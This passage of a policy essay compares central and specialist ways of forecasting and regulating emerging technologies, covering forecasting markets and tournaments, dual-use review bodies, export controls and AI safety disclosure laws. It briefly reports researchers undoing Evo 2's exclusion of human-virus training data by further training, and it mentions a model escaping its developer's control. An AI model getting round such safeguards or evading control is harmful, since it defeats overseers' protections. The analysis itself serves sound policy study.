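The largest test of the forecasting methods began as a project for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them against what happened. Six of the eight methods did better than random guessing.

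In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), part of the same line of research, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues looked at nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or covered a shorter period. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Regulators need both predictions, because they must decide whether to prepare a rule and when to have it ready.

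This supports having a central office, which could choose the better methods for every field. But Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, and their data did not explain why. Perhaps computing produces more measurements, which make trends easier to follow.

An older set of forecasts shows a much bigger gap between fields. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts judge the list (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Kahn and Wiener made all the forecasts at the same time, so differences between forecasters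 cannot explain the gap.

Uneven accuracy would be a reason to prefer specialist offices only if specialists did better in the difficult fields. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that accuracy was unrelated to expertise in the specific subject and at best weakly related to general technical expertise. This is not strong support for generalists either, because fewer than half of the predictions came true and the forecasters lived in a very different world.

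Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves. This difference matters more to a regulator than the gap between fields. An office might correctly predict that companies will sell brain-stimulating headsets in five years and still not know whether employers will pressure staff to wear them.

We can learn only a limited amount from old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that forecasts looking ten or more years ahead were often too vague to score. The Defense Department's analysts could check only forecasts with a definite event and date, and the vague ones they left out may well have been worse.

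### SciCast

The United States has tried something close to Baum's central forecasting operation. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid George Mason University to build SciCast, a prediction market covering all of science and technology that anyone could join. By May 2015, its more than 11,000 registered users had made over 129,000 forecasts on 1,275 questions, according to the university's *SciCast Annual Report (2015)*.

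Users did not trade shares. They changed the probability of an answer directly and won or lost points once the result was known. If a user changed the probability of the answer that turned out to be correct from p to x, the payment was:

points = 100 × log₂(x/p)

A user who raises the market's estimate of an event's chance from 1% to 51% gains about 570 points if the event happens and loses about 100 if it does not. Raising the estimate from 98% to 99% also risks 100 points but can gain only 1.5. The formula therefore rewards people for finding big mistakes, whatever the subject.

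SciCast also let users link questions. A materials scientist could forecast the date of a new sensor assuming somebody had first demonstrated a graphene antenna, without judging how likely the antenna was. Users and staff created 494 such links. Linking questions would be particularly useful for products like the brain implant, which depend on progress in several fields, but separate forecasting offices would find it difficult.

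The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probability of each possible answer and the result (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong). Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. On questions with two answers, giving each a 50% chance scores 0.5. SciCast averaged 0.240 on these questions, about what a forecaster would get by always giving the right answer a 65% chance. SciCast was also 18–23% more accurate than a plain average of its users' own estimates. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* gives a higher, best-case figure of "up to 40%" better than existing benchmarks.

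Prizes seemed to make forecasts much more accurate. *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy 2018) reports an average error of 0.3 overall and 0.1 with prizes. Some of that difference probably comes from the questions, since those outside the main prize experiment all had longer horizons.

Evidence about what makes a good forecaster also supports a general office, though only slightly. Among the traits SciCast had measured by late 2014, the best predictor of accuracy was the score on a test of open-mindedness, meaning willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.32, compared with 0.08 for education and 0.07 for holding a patent. A correlation of 0.32 explains only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between people. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that choosing the most skilled forecasters improved accuracy much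 more than choosing between a market and a poll. If skilled forecasters are scarce, it makes sense for several fields to share them.

SciCast's overall scores, however, average over all its fields, so they could hide a gap like the one Albright found. Small experiments suggest that the best forecasting method may also vary by field. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes markets on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Markets with only human traders did best in psychology, while mixed human-AI markets did best in sociology and political science. Each field had few questions, so the rankings could easily change.

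A bigger problem is that some of a regulator's questions don't suit a prediction market. George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) gives the example of whether Amazon would use drones for commercial deliveries by the end of 2017. Users put the chance slightly above 50%. Another question was how much the consumer version of Google Glass, a computer worn like glasses, would cost, but Google stopped selling the prototype in 2015 without releasing a consumer version. A regulator would want to know whether drones would invade people's privacy, or how strangers would react to someone wearing a camera on their face. Those questions are much harder to settle with a yes or no by a set date.

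Prediction markets also have trouble with long horizons, because few people want to tie up money for a decade. Their most impressive results come from events with a fixed date, such as elections, unlike the release of an engineered pathogen. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a comparison with 964 polls across five US presidential elections, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time.

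SciCast had stopped running by 2018. IARPA had planned the programme to last two years, which is sensible for an experiment but much too short for an office that is supposed to watch technologies develop.

### The tournament on catastrophic risks

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought together 169 people to predict dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many topics. Over four months they made forecasts, debated them and revised them.

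This is a useful test of Baum's argument, because a central office would employ roughly the same kind of people as superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The results below are a selection from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Each percentage is the probability that a group had given to what happened.

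| Question | Superforecasters | Subject experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did, in July 2025 |
| AI score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher than expected |
| AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than expected |
| AI score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
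| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | **$7.50/kg** |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | **0.01 million tonnes** |

Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. An office that responded to its AI errors by expecting faster progress everywhere would have made its climate forecasts worse.

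In the AI rows, the experts did better than the superforecasters, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% compared with 9.7%, but they did worse in the climate rows. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which was more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts may have known more about AI, or they may have been optimistic about their own subjects and lucky on AI.

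Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suited these rules. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no evidence that it beat the assumption that trends would continue.

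A central office could apply both lessons with little effort, by starting with the trend wherever there is one and combining many people's forecasts. Neither lesson helps much with technologies nobody has thought of, and those were one of Baum's main reasons for wanting the office.

The tournament also could not show whom to believe about the worst dangers, because people who did well on the short-term questions had no consistent view of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

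### Expert panels and AI forecasters

In November 2025, after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy about once a month. Frequent surveys should show how quickly experts change their minds, and scoring their forecasts later will show whether they were right to. The panel is also a small model for a shared office, because one organisation supplies the method and experts in a single field supply the forecasts.

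AI may lower the cost of forecasting. The institute also runs ForecastBench, a continuous test of forecasting by people and AI models, and in July 2026 it reported that AI models had matched superforecasters. If that is right, one office could afford forecasts on thousands of questions in every field.

Critics dispute what the test measures. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten that price, including the superforecasters' median and the AI models. The two could therefore score alike largely by staying close to the price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly very short-term. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it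 sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but its point about horizons is fair.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

For more than two decades the US Congress had its own office for studying every kind of technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The 1972 act that created the OTA required it to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. As Greely describes, its 12-member board had equal numbers from each chamber and from each main party. The OTA produced more than 750 reports.

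The OTA had about 140 permanent staff and cost a little over $20 million a year near the end. It was shared across technologies and relied on outsiders for most of its specialist knowledge. For each major study, a small staff team worked with an advisory panel of outside specialists and people with a stake in the subject, then set out options for Congress, usually without recommending one. Its reports seldom gave dated probabilities, so it is hard to compare their accuracy with SciCast's.

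In 1995 a new Republican majority, led in the House by Newt Gingrich, cut off the OTA's funding despite its balanced board. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could revive the office by funding it again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later took over part of the work. It began producing technology assessments in 2002 and created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019.

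The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied many technologies but regulated none, which shows that one office can study many fields without a single regulatory regime. Relying on one office is risky, however, because a single budget decision ended the OTA's work in every field. Specialist offices would be no safer individually, but Congress would have to close all of them to stop work in every field.

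### One group to scan and several to audit

Greely thinks horizon scanning is already common but its results get too little attention. He proposes a high-profile Horizon Scanning Group with at least ten full-time professionals from a wide range of sciences, including at least one expert in law or political science. Each year it would publish a report on perhaps five technologies, chosen for their plausibility and likely effects, with fairly specific suggestions for what to do about each.

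The group would cost $5–10 million a year and have guaranteed funding for its first ten years. After a short probation, its experts could lose their jobs mid-contract only for good cause. These protections would have helped the OTA, though Greely admits that governments may be unwilling or unable to promise money for so long. He suggests that science academies or an international body could set up the group with money from foundations and charities, and he would avoid corporate funding.

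Because even good forecasts miss a lot, Greely also wants Technology Audit Groups to follow technologies after people start using them. Each group would study one technology and report regularly on how it is changing, where people use it, what good and harm it is doing, and what should happen next. He suggests human genome editing, AI, outer space, new energy technologies and changes in agriculture as possible first subjects. Together the groups would cost about five times as much as the scanning group.

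This division of labour fits the evidence better than a purely central or specialist system. Someone has to look for technologies that belong to no existing field, and generalists can do that. Tracking the effects of gene editing on patients, or of new crops on farmers, takes years of work by people who know the subject. If scanners and auditors shared an overseer, as Greely suggests they might, the scanners could learn which of their warnings had been right.

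I expect a shared office with specialist panels to be better than separate offices at writing clear questions, scoring and combining forecasts, and spotting connections between fields. It would probably be no better at judging whether a particular nanotube will damage the lungs.

### From a warning to action

Gene editing is Greely's main example of a warning that people heeded. Scholars had debated altering human embryos since the 1960s, but without urgency, because nobody could do it. In 2012 scientists published a much easier way to edit DNA, called CRISPR. In January 2015 Greely and 13 other academics met in California and agreed that nobody should use CRISPR to make heritable changes to people until it was safe and society approved. They published their conclusions in *Science* that March, and American, British and Chinese academies helped hold an international summit in December.

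In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos anyway, and twin girls were born from them. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Greely calls the episode a partial success because the earlier discussions had prepared scientists to condemn He almost unanimously. That is a modest achievement for a warning given three years in advance, and it owed a lot to who gave the warning. Two of them had Nobel Prizes and had helped to organise a famous 1975 meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, whereas a new office would have to earn that kind of attention.

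Even a good office would raise many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it watches 100 technologies, of which five will turn out to be dangerous. It warns about four of those five, and also about ten of the 95 harmless ones. Only four of its 14 warnings, or 29%, are right. A precaution that would fully prevent the harm is therefore worth taking in response to a warning only if it costs less than 29% of what the harm would cost.

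Many precautions, such as paying for toxicology studies or asking laboratories to report accidents, would easily pass this test, but a ban on a promising medical technology often would not. This partly answers the objection that forecasts are too poor to legislate on, because most of the useful measures a forecasting office could trigger are not laws.

After a forecasting office issues a warning, somebody still has to take the precaution. Greely notes that Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Singapore explicitly connect horizon scanning to general policymaking. A government could go a little further and require the relevant regulator to answer each warning publicly within a few months, even if only to say that it plans to do nothing. If no regulator covers the technology, the government would first have to decide who should reply.

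## Do judgments about dual use carry over between technologies?

When a forecasting office warns that a technology could be dangerous, somebody has to decide whether the benefits justify the risk. Baum thought one group of experts could become good at making this judgment for every technology. The questions the group would ask carry over almost unchanged from one field to another, but most of the answers depend on technical details that a virologist would know and a chemist would not, or vice versa.

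The term "dual use" has two meanings. In export law, a dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. In research policy, the term usually means work that could help people but that someone could also misuse, whether or not the military is involved. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) trace concern about dual use from nuclear research in the 1950s to biology in the 1970s. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) states that its use of the term does not determine which export rules apply.

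### One set of questions, three technologies

A dual-use review has roughly five steps. Reviewers identify how someone could misuse the work, estimate who could misuse it, weigh the benefits, look for a safer way to get the same benefits, and choose a restriction if they still need one.

Here are three invented cases. A university team wants to study how a dangerous virus spreads. A company wants to publish the weights of a powerful AI model, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers. A start-up has made a nano-sized metal powder that could improve engine fuel, but it burns so fast that it might also be useful in explosives.

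| Step | Virus study | AI model weights | Metal powder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the misuse | Using the results to make a virus more dangerous | Fraud, hacking or help with weapons | Making a more powerful explosive |
| Estimate who could do it | People with a laboratory and the skill to use it | Anybody with suitable computers | Anybody who can buy or make enough powder |
| Weigh the benefit | Better vaccines and earlier warning of outbreaks | Cheaper AI and independent research on the model | More efficient engines |
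| Look for a safer way | Study a harmless relative of the virus | Let people use the model on the company's servers | Sell the powder already mixed into fuel |
| Choose a restriction | Stricter containment, or fewer details in the paper | Access for approved users only | Checks on buyers and limits on quantity |

Reviewers in any field can list possible misuses, but the list is much longer for a general-purpose AI model than for a powder. Reviewers who look only for misuse can also miss the main danger. The powder is most likely to hurt the workers who breathe it in, even if nobody misuses it.

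Estimating who could do harm works in broadly the same way across technologies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) divides the people who might misuse biological AI into lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states, and the same four categories would work for the powder. But measuring how much each group gains takes specialist experiments. The paper cites a randomised study of 153 people in which AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Neither result would help someone reviewing the powder, and the laboratory result may already be out of date for someone reviewing a new AI model.

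The three cases also differ in how easily the dangerous thing multiplies. A virus copies itself and people can copy weights at almost no cost, but somebody has to manufacture every kilogram of powder. The government can stop further sales of a powder that was wrongly approved, but nobody can get released weights back, so reviewers should be surer before approving weights.

### Weighing risks that nobody can measure

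*Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* (2014) argues that there is too little data to weigh benefit against risk convincingly even for a single experiment, although this looks like the most general step in judging dual use because the arithmetic is the same for every technology.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a virus study has benefits worth $5 million and that misuse would do $10 billion of damage. Some of the dangerous information may already be public, so the expected damage from the study depends on how much it adds to the chance of misuse. If it adds 2 in 10,000, the expected damage is $2 million and the study is worth doing. If it adds 20 in 10,000, the expected damage is $20 million and the study is not worth doing. Two competent virologists could easily disagree by that much, and a general expert on risk would have no way to settle the disagreement.

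Now suppose a version of the study using a harmless relative of the virus would give 80% of the benefit and add a tenth as much risk.

| Net value ($ million) | Low estimate of added risk | High estimate of added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 3 | −15 |
| Safer version | 3.8 | 2 |

The safer version is better on both estimates, so the reviewers can recommend it without settling their disagreement. This makes the search for safer methods especially useful when nobody can measure the risk, and a general procedure can require that search in every field. The European Commission already asks applicants for EU research funding to explain how they will reduce the risk of misuse. Its suggestions include changing the research design, for instance by using dummy data. But only someone who knows the field can judge whether a study using dummy data, or a harmless virus, would still answer the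 scientific question.

Choosing a restriction also requires both general and specialist knowledge. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of protection for biological data that people could use to train AI models. Most of the protective tools come from other fields, including hardware keys, records of who opened which file, and secure systems like OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers in England analyse health records without taking the data away. But sorting the data into levels requires detailed knowledge of viruses, and Bloomfield and colleagues call even their own sorting preliminary.

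A specialist in one field can also misjudge a restriction whose effectiveness depends on another field. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that generates DNA sequences, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers partly undid this precaution by training the model further on data from 110 such viruses. A virologist unfamiliar with this kind of retraining might have thought the precaution was enough.

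### Germany's committees

In Germany, more than a hundred committees review risky research, asking broadly similar questions in every field. The German Ethics Council, which advises on policy, recommended national legislation, among other measures. The German Research Foundation, a major funder, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, preferred to let scientists regulate themselves. Salloch (2018) argues in *The dual use of research ethics committees* that this kind of self-regulation is not enough to protect against biological threats.

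The two scientific organisations published recommendations in 2014 and set up a Joint Committee to help institutions follow them. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, count at least 122 ethics committees or similar bodies, which advise more than 300 research institutions. Some serve several institutions, including one that 15 Bavarian universities share. The Joint Committee supports these bodies but leaves individual cases to them.

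In 2020 it published a set of key questions that any of them can use. Most correspond to the five steps above. Reviewers ask about the purpose of the research, the likelihood and scale of misuse, the harm that might come from not doing the work, and whether another research strategy would reduce the risk. They also ask whether they have the expertise to judge the project or need to bring somebody in. The Joint Committee's examples of research that raises such questions include building a horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, improving brain-computer interfaces that might one day reveal a user's passwords, and studying which online material radicalises young people.

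In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, the committees reported at least 124 cases, and they advised outright against nine. The cases came from about a dozen subject areas. The latest survey, for 2022 and 2023, gives more detail on at least 30 of them:

- Seven projects were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science. For the other 15, nobody stated the field.
- The committees approved at least seven projects without conditions and eleven with conditions. They advised against two entirely and discouraged parts of some others.

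Some of the conditions were highly technical. Committees recommended stricter laboratory containment than the state authority had required, or told researchers not to create new variants of a pathogen. Sometimes they wanted to see risky results again before publication.

The committees needed much less knowledge of the technology for the two outright negative votes. One committee rejected an energy project because it considered the project an arms collaboration. Another rejected a project because the Chinese partners were known to work with the military. Two votes are far too few to prove anything, but they suggest that judgments about partners and purposes carry over between fields better than judgments about experiments.

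Judging partners also takes expertise, but of a different kind. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert doubt that the committees can handle geopolitical questions that require a precise understanding of another country's research system. A university's biologists and engineers could consult the same expert on China, so this expertise would be worth sharing across fields. In December 2025 the federal research ministry, the state science ministries and the main research organisations agreed on key points for a national platform on research security, according to the University of Jena's *Establishment of a national platform for research safety*.

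The committees have had little chance to get good at their work. In the latest survey, only 11 of the 59 committees at the institutions that answered reported cases. Members have other jobs, and complex cases can require a lot of reading in an unfamiliar field. A university's vice-president for research often chairs the committee, so the committee loses some experience when the university replaces that person.

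### China's ethics review

China's version is compulsory and even broader. In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures for science and technology ethics review, which took effect that December. The measures cover research on people (including their biological samples and personal data), research on animals, and other work that could create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Organisations that do ethically sensitive work in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics review committee of at least seven members.

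This is a wider task than dual-use review, because the committees also consider matters such as consent and animal welfare. For the most sensitive work, the measures add a second review by outside experts. A list of seven kinds of activity determines which projects need it. The list includes:

- creating new species that could have a major effect on health or the environment
- basic research that alters the genes of human embryos
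- clinical research on brain-computer interfaces that require surgery
- building algorithms that can mobilise public opinion
- building highly autonomous decision systems for situations where safety or health is at risk.

A clinical trial of a surgically implanted device that lets paralysed patients move a cursor with their brain signals would therefore need both reviews. The metal powder would not need the second review, because the list has no entry for nanomaterials, and it has none for quantum computing either. A study that changed an existing virus would fall mainly under China's separate biosecurity rules.

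The procedure is general, but a list of specific technologies triggers its strictest part, and officials will have to update that list as new fields appear. Officials can also skip the outside review where a specialised approval system already checks the ethics. Although the country has one ethics procedure for all of science, its industry ministry proposed further measures only for AI in August 2025, under which reviewers would look at details such as the choice of training data and the robustness of the system.

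### American rules for risky biology

The United States has written separate rules for risky biological research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, these have included binding regulations on certain pathogens and toxins, advice on good laboratory practice, and conditions on government grants. Some apply only to federally funded research.

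The 2024 policy combined three earlier funding policies, from 2012, 2014 and 2017. Institutions had a year to prepare before it took effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, until a new policy was ready. PolicyRisk notes that under the order's grant terms, recipients risked losing eligibility for five years. But Reason (2025) reported that by September the deadlines for the new restrictions had passed without any policy.

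The White House finally approved the replacement on 20 July 2026. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven dangerous outcomes, such as helping an agent to spread or to resist treatment. Agencies may not fund research that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of reaching it, if the consequences for society could be serious. If a project might only potentially lead to such an outcome, it goes through several reviews:

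1. The researcher and a local committee of at least five life scientists assess the risks and benefits, and plan changes to the experiment that would keep it out of the banned category.
2. A single national review body examines the assessment and the plan. It should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable.
3. The funding agency decides.

These steps look a lot like Germany's, although the United States applies them to a single field. The national body gives every funding agency the same reviewers, so the policy joins up review across agencies but doesn't extend it to other technologies.

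Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, points out that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy considers the possible consequences of the research. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the new policy replaces several "complex and subjective" ones with a single clear standard. The new test does not seem less subjective, because anybody can check whether a virus is on a list, while predicting "significant negative societal consequences" takes a great deal of judgment. The better argument for the change is that the new test can cover a dangerous agent that nobody thought to list.

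The government has largely decided in advance that the benefits of the banned research are too small. Infectious disease experts disagree, and told Infection Control Today that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026).

The policy also has gaps. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. A group of officials will monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The government encourages but does not require private laboratories that take no federal money to follow the policy, and it acknowledges that covering them fully would take a new law.

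Specialisation has not made the American rules stable. Between May 2024 and July 2026, the same biologists had to deal with a new policy, an order suspending some of their work, and another new policy.

### Export control lists

Export controls use one procedure for every technology but describe each technology separately. Under the EU's dual-use regulation of 2021, an exporter checks whether a product is on a long technical list. If it is, the exporter usually needs a licence. Officials consider the destination, the buyer and the intended use when deciding whether to grant it.

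The dual-use list defines its entries in very different ways: pathogens by name, carbon fibres by stiffness and strength, and quantum computers by the number and error rate of their qubits (their basic units). An official who can decide how stiff a fibre must be before it matters to a missile maker has no particular insight into qubits. Governments therefore rely on specialists to write the entries, while one licensing office can handle the applications.

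The regulation also has a rule for products that are not on the list. An exporter who knows that a buyer wants such a product for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon must tell the authorities, who decide whether the sale needs a licence. This rule can cover even a brand-new technology because it depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer. The German committees' two negative votes were based on similar knowledge.

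AI weights fit this system badly. In January 2025 the US government extended its export controls to the weights of the most powerful AI models, with a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train them. It exempted published weights, so the controls would not have stopped the company in the example above from releasing its model worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

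Export controls also show a danger of making decisions for every technology in one place. Many countries take much of their control list from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that decides by consensus. Russia is a member, and after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 the group struggled to agree on new entries. The political dispute had nothing to do with quantum computing, but it held up controls on quantum computers until several countries introduced their own.

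### Consistent decisions and good ones

Germany's committees provide the best test of whether a common procedure makes decisions more consistent, although consistency was never quite their aim. The Joint Committee deliberately avoids universal criteria or "red lines" and wants each case judged in its local setting. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert think the latest figures have limited value for comparing disciplines, because half the cases have no stated field and many descriptions are vague, probably to protect confidentiality.

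It is even harder to tell whether the decisions were good. The committees advised outright against about 7% of their reported cases, which could mean that very little research is dangerous or that the committees are lenient. The figure also leaves out projects that never reached a committee, and the people responsible for this work estimated their committees' visibility within their own institutions at less than 50% on average. The votes are only advisory, and the surveys do not track whether researchers followed them.

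Outcome data are no better elsewhere. No national figures seem to be public on how often Chinese reviewers refuse or change a project. The American review body is too new to have a record, but it could eventually produce the most useful data. It must publish an annual report on its recommendations, though it can leave out sensitive information. It may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not covered. Publishing the audit results would show how often researchers overlook a danger in their own work, which the German surveys cannot show.

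A direct test of consistency would need fairly few resources: send the same ten proposals, from several fields, to a dozen committees and compare their answers. Half the committees could use the common questions and half their usual methods. Some members of the Joint Committee have tried the key questions in a simulated consultation about AI software that can search for toxic molecules, but a single simulation cannot show whether another committee would have agreed.

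The strongest argument for a general review body is that its members would get more practice. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends standard screening questions at each institution and a national panel for difficult cases. Such a panel would see far more of these cases than a typical German committee, which may go years without one. It would still need specialists, but it could bring them in as the University of Mannheim does. Mannheim's ethics committee adds two members with the relevant expertise whenever a case raises security concerns. If a national panel had heard all the German cases in the latest survey, its permanent members would have had at least 15 a year to learn from.

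## Can one transparency standard fit every laboratory?

A review panel can judge only the research it hears about, and laboratories often have good reasons not to disclose it. Baum wanted one transparency standard for all laboratories because he thought the risks of every emerging technology arise in research and development, among people a regulator can identify. That premise fits some fields much better than others.

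### Finding the developers

The table compares frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), high-containment biology laboratories (which use sealed rooms and filtered air to keep dangerous microbes in) and nanomaterial producers. The numbers are rough.

| | Frontier AI developers | High-containment biology laboratories | Nanomaterial producers |
|---|---|---|---|
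| **How many** | Probably a few dozen at most | About 50 at the highest level of containment, thousands at the level below | Hundreds in France alone |
| **Who owns them** | Mostly companies | Mostly governments and universities | Companies of every size |
| **What an outsider can observe** | Data centres and released models | The building, but seldom the experiments | Finished products, with an electron microscope |
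| **Where harm could start** | In the laboratory or with users | Mostly in the laboratory, through an accident or theft | Mostly in factories, homes and waste |

AI developers are easy to find because training a frontier model takes so much computing. Three American states define such a model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a company with 30,000 of them would need about three months:

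10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds ≈ 96 days

A company can hardly hide that many chips from its suppliers and its power company, but nobody outside the building can tell what the chips are computing. Baum's premise works for a model that escapes its developer's control during testing. It works less well for fraud or hacking by customers. A developer can watch for such misuse on its own servers, but it loses that ability once it publishes the model's weights.

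A transparency standard for laboratories best suits those that handle the deadliest pathogens, since an accident or theft would start there. But some of the work that matters for biosecurity now happens elsewhere. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. In a sample of 57 leading tools, 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Someone could design a dangerous sequence with a tool written by programmers who have never handled a pathogen, then order the DNA from a commercial supplier.

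It is sometimes unclear who "the laboratory" is. The roadmap *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for customers who send instructions remotely. If a customer in one country uses an AI agent to direct robots in another, a regulator could reasonably ask the customer, the robots' owner or the agent's developer to register. The roadmap also describes start-ups that have raised hundreds of millions of dollars for robotic laboratories and published little peer-reviewed evidence of what they can do.

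A single transparency standard for laboratories fits nanomaterial producers worst. About 670 companies and other organisations filed declarations in 2013, the first year of a compulsory French register, and much of what they declared was ordinary industrial material such as carbon black and silica. People are exposed to these materials when they handle the powder at work or sand down a painted wall, and a regulator would learn little about either kind of exposure from even a perfectly transparent research laboratory.

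### What AI developers must disclose

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to register from that same day, and to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors from 2028. In the EU, developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

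| | Models covered | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Over 10²⁶ operations | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| **New York** | Over 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **Illinois** | Over 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
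| **EU** | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Independent testing, or a justification for going without | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the other duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue (with their affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three laws mention only large ones, so a smaller company that hid an incident would apparently not be fined under these laws.

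The state laws are so similar that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. At least within one field, governments can evidently converge on a standard without merging their regulators.

The states and the EU differ more in what officials get to see. California, New York and Illinois let developers black out trade secrets in the documents they publish if they explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. An Illinois auditor can read the unredacted documents, but the developer may redact the auditor's report before the state sees it.

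Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted report on each model by the time it goes on sale, unless national security law requires redactions. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can check whether the developer's interpretation of the results is reasonable. Developers normally have to update the report on their most capable models every six months.

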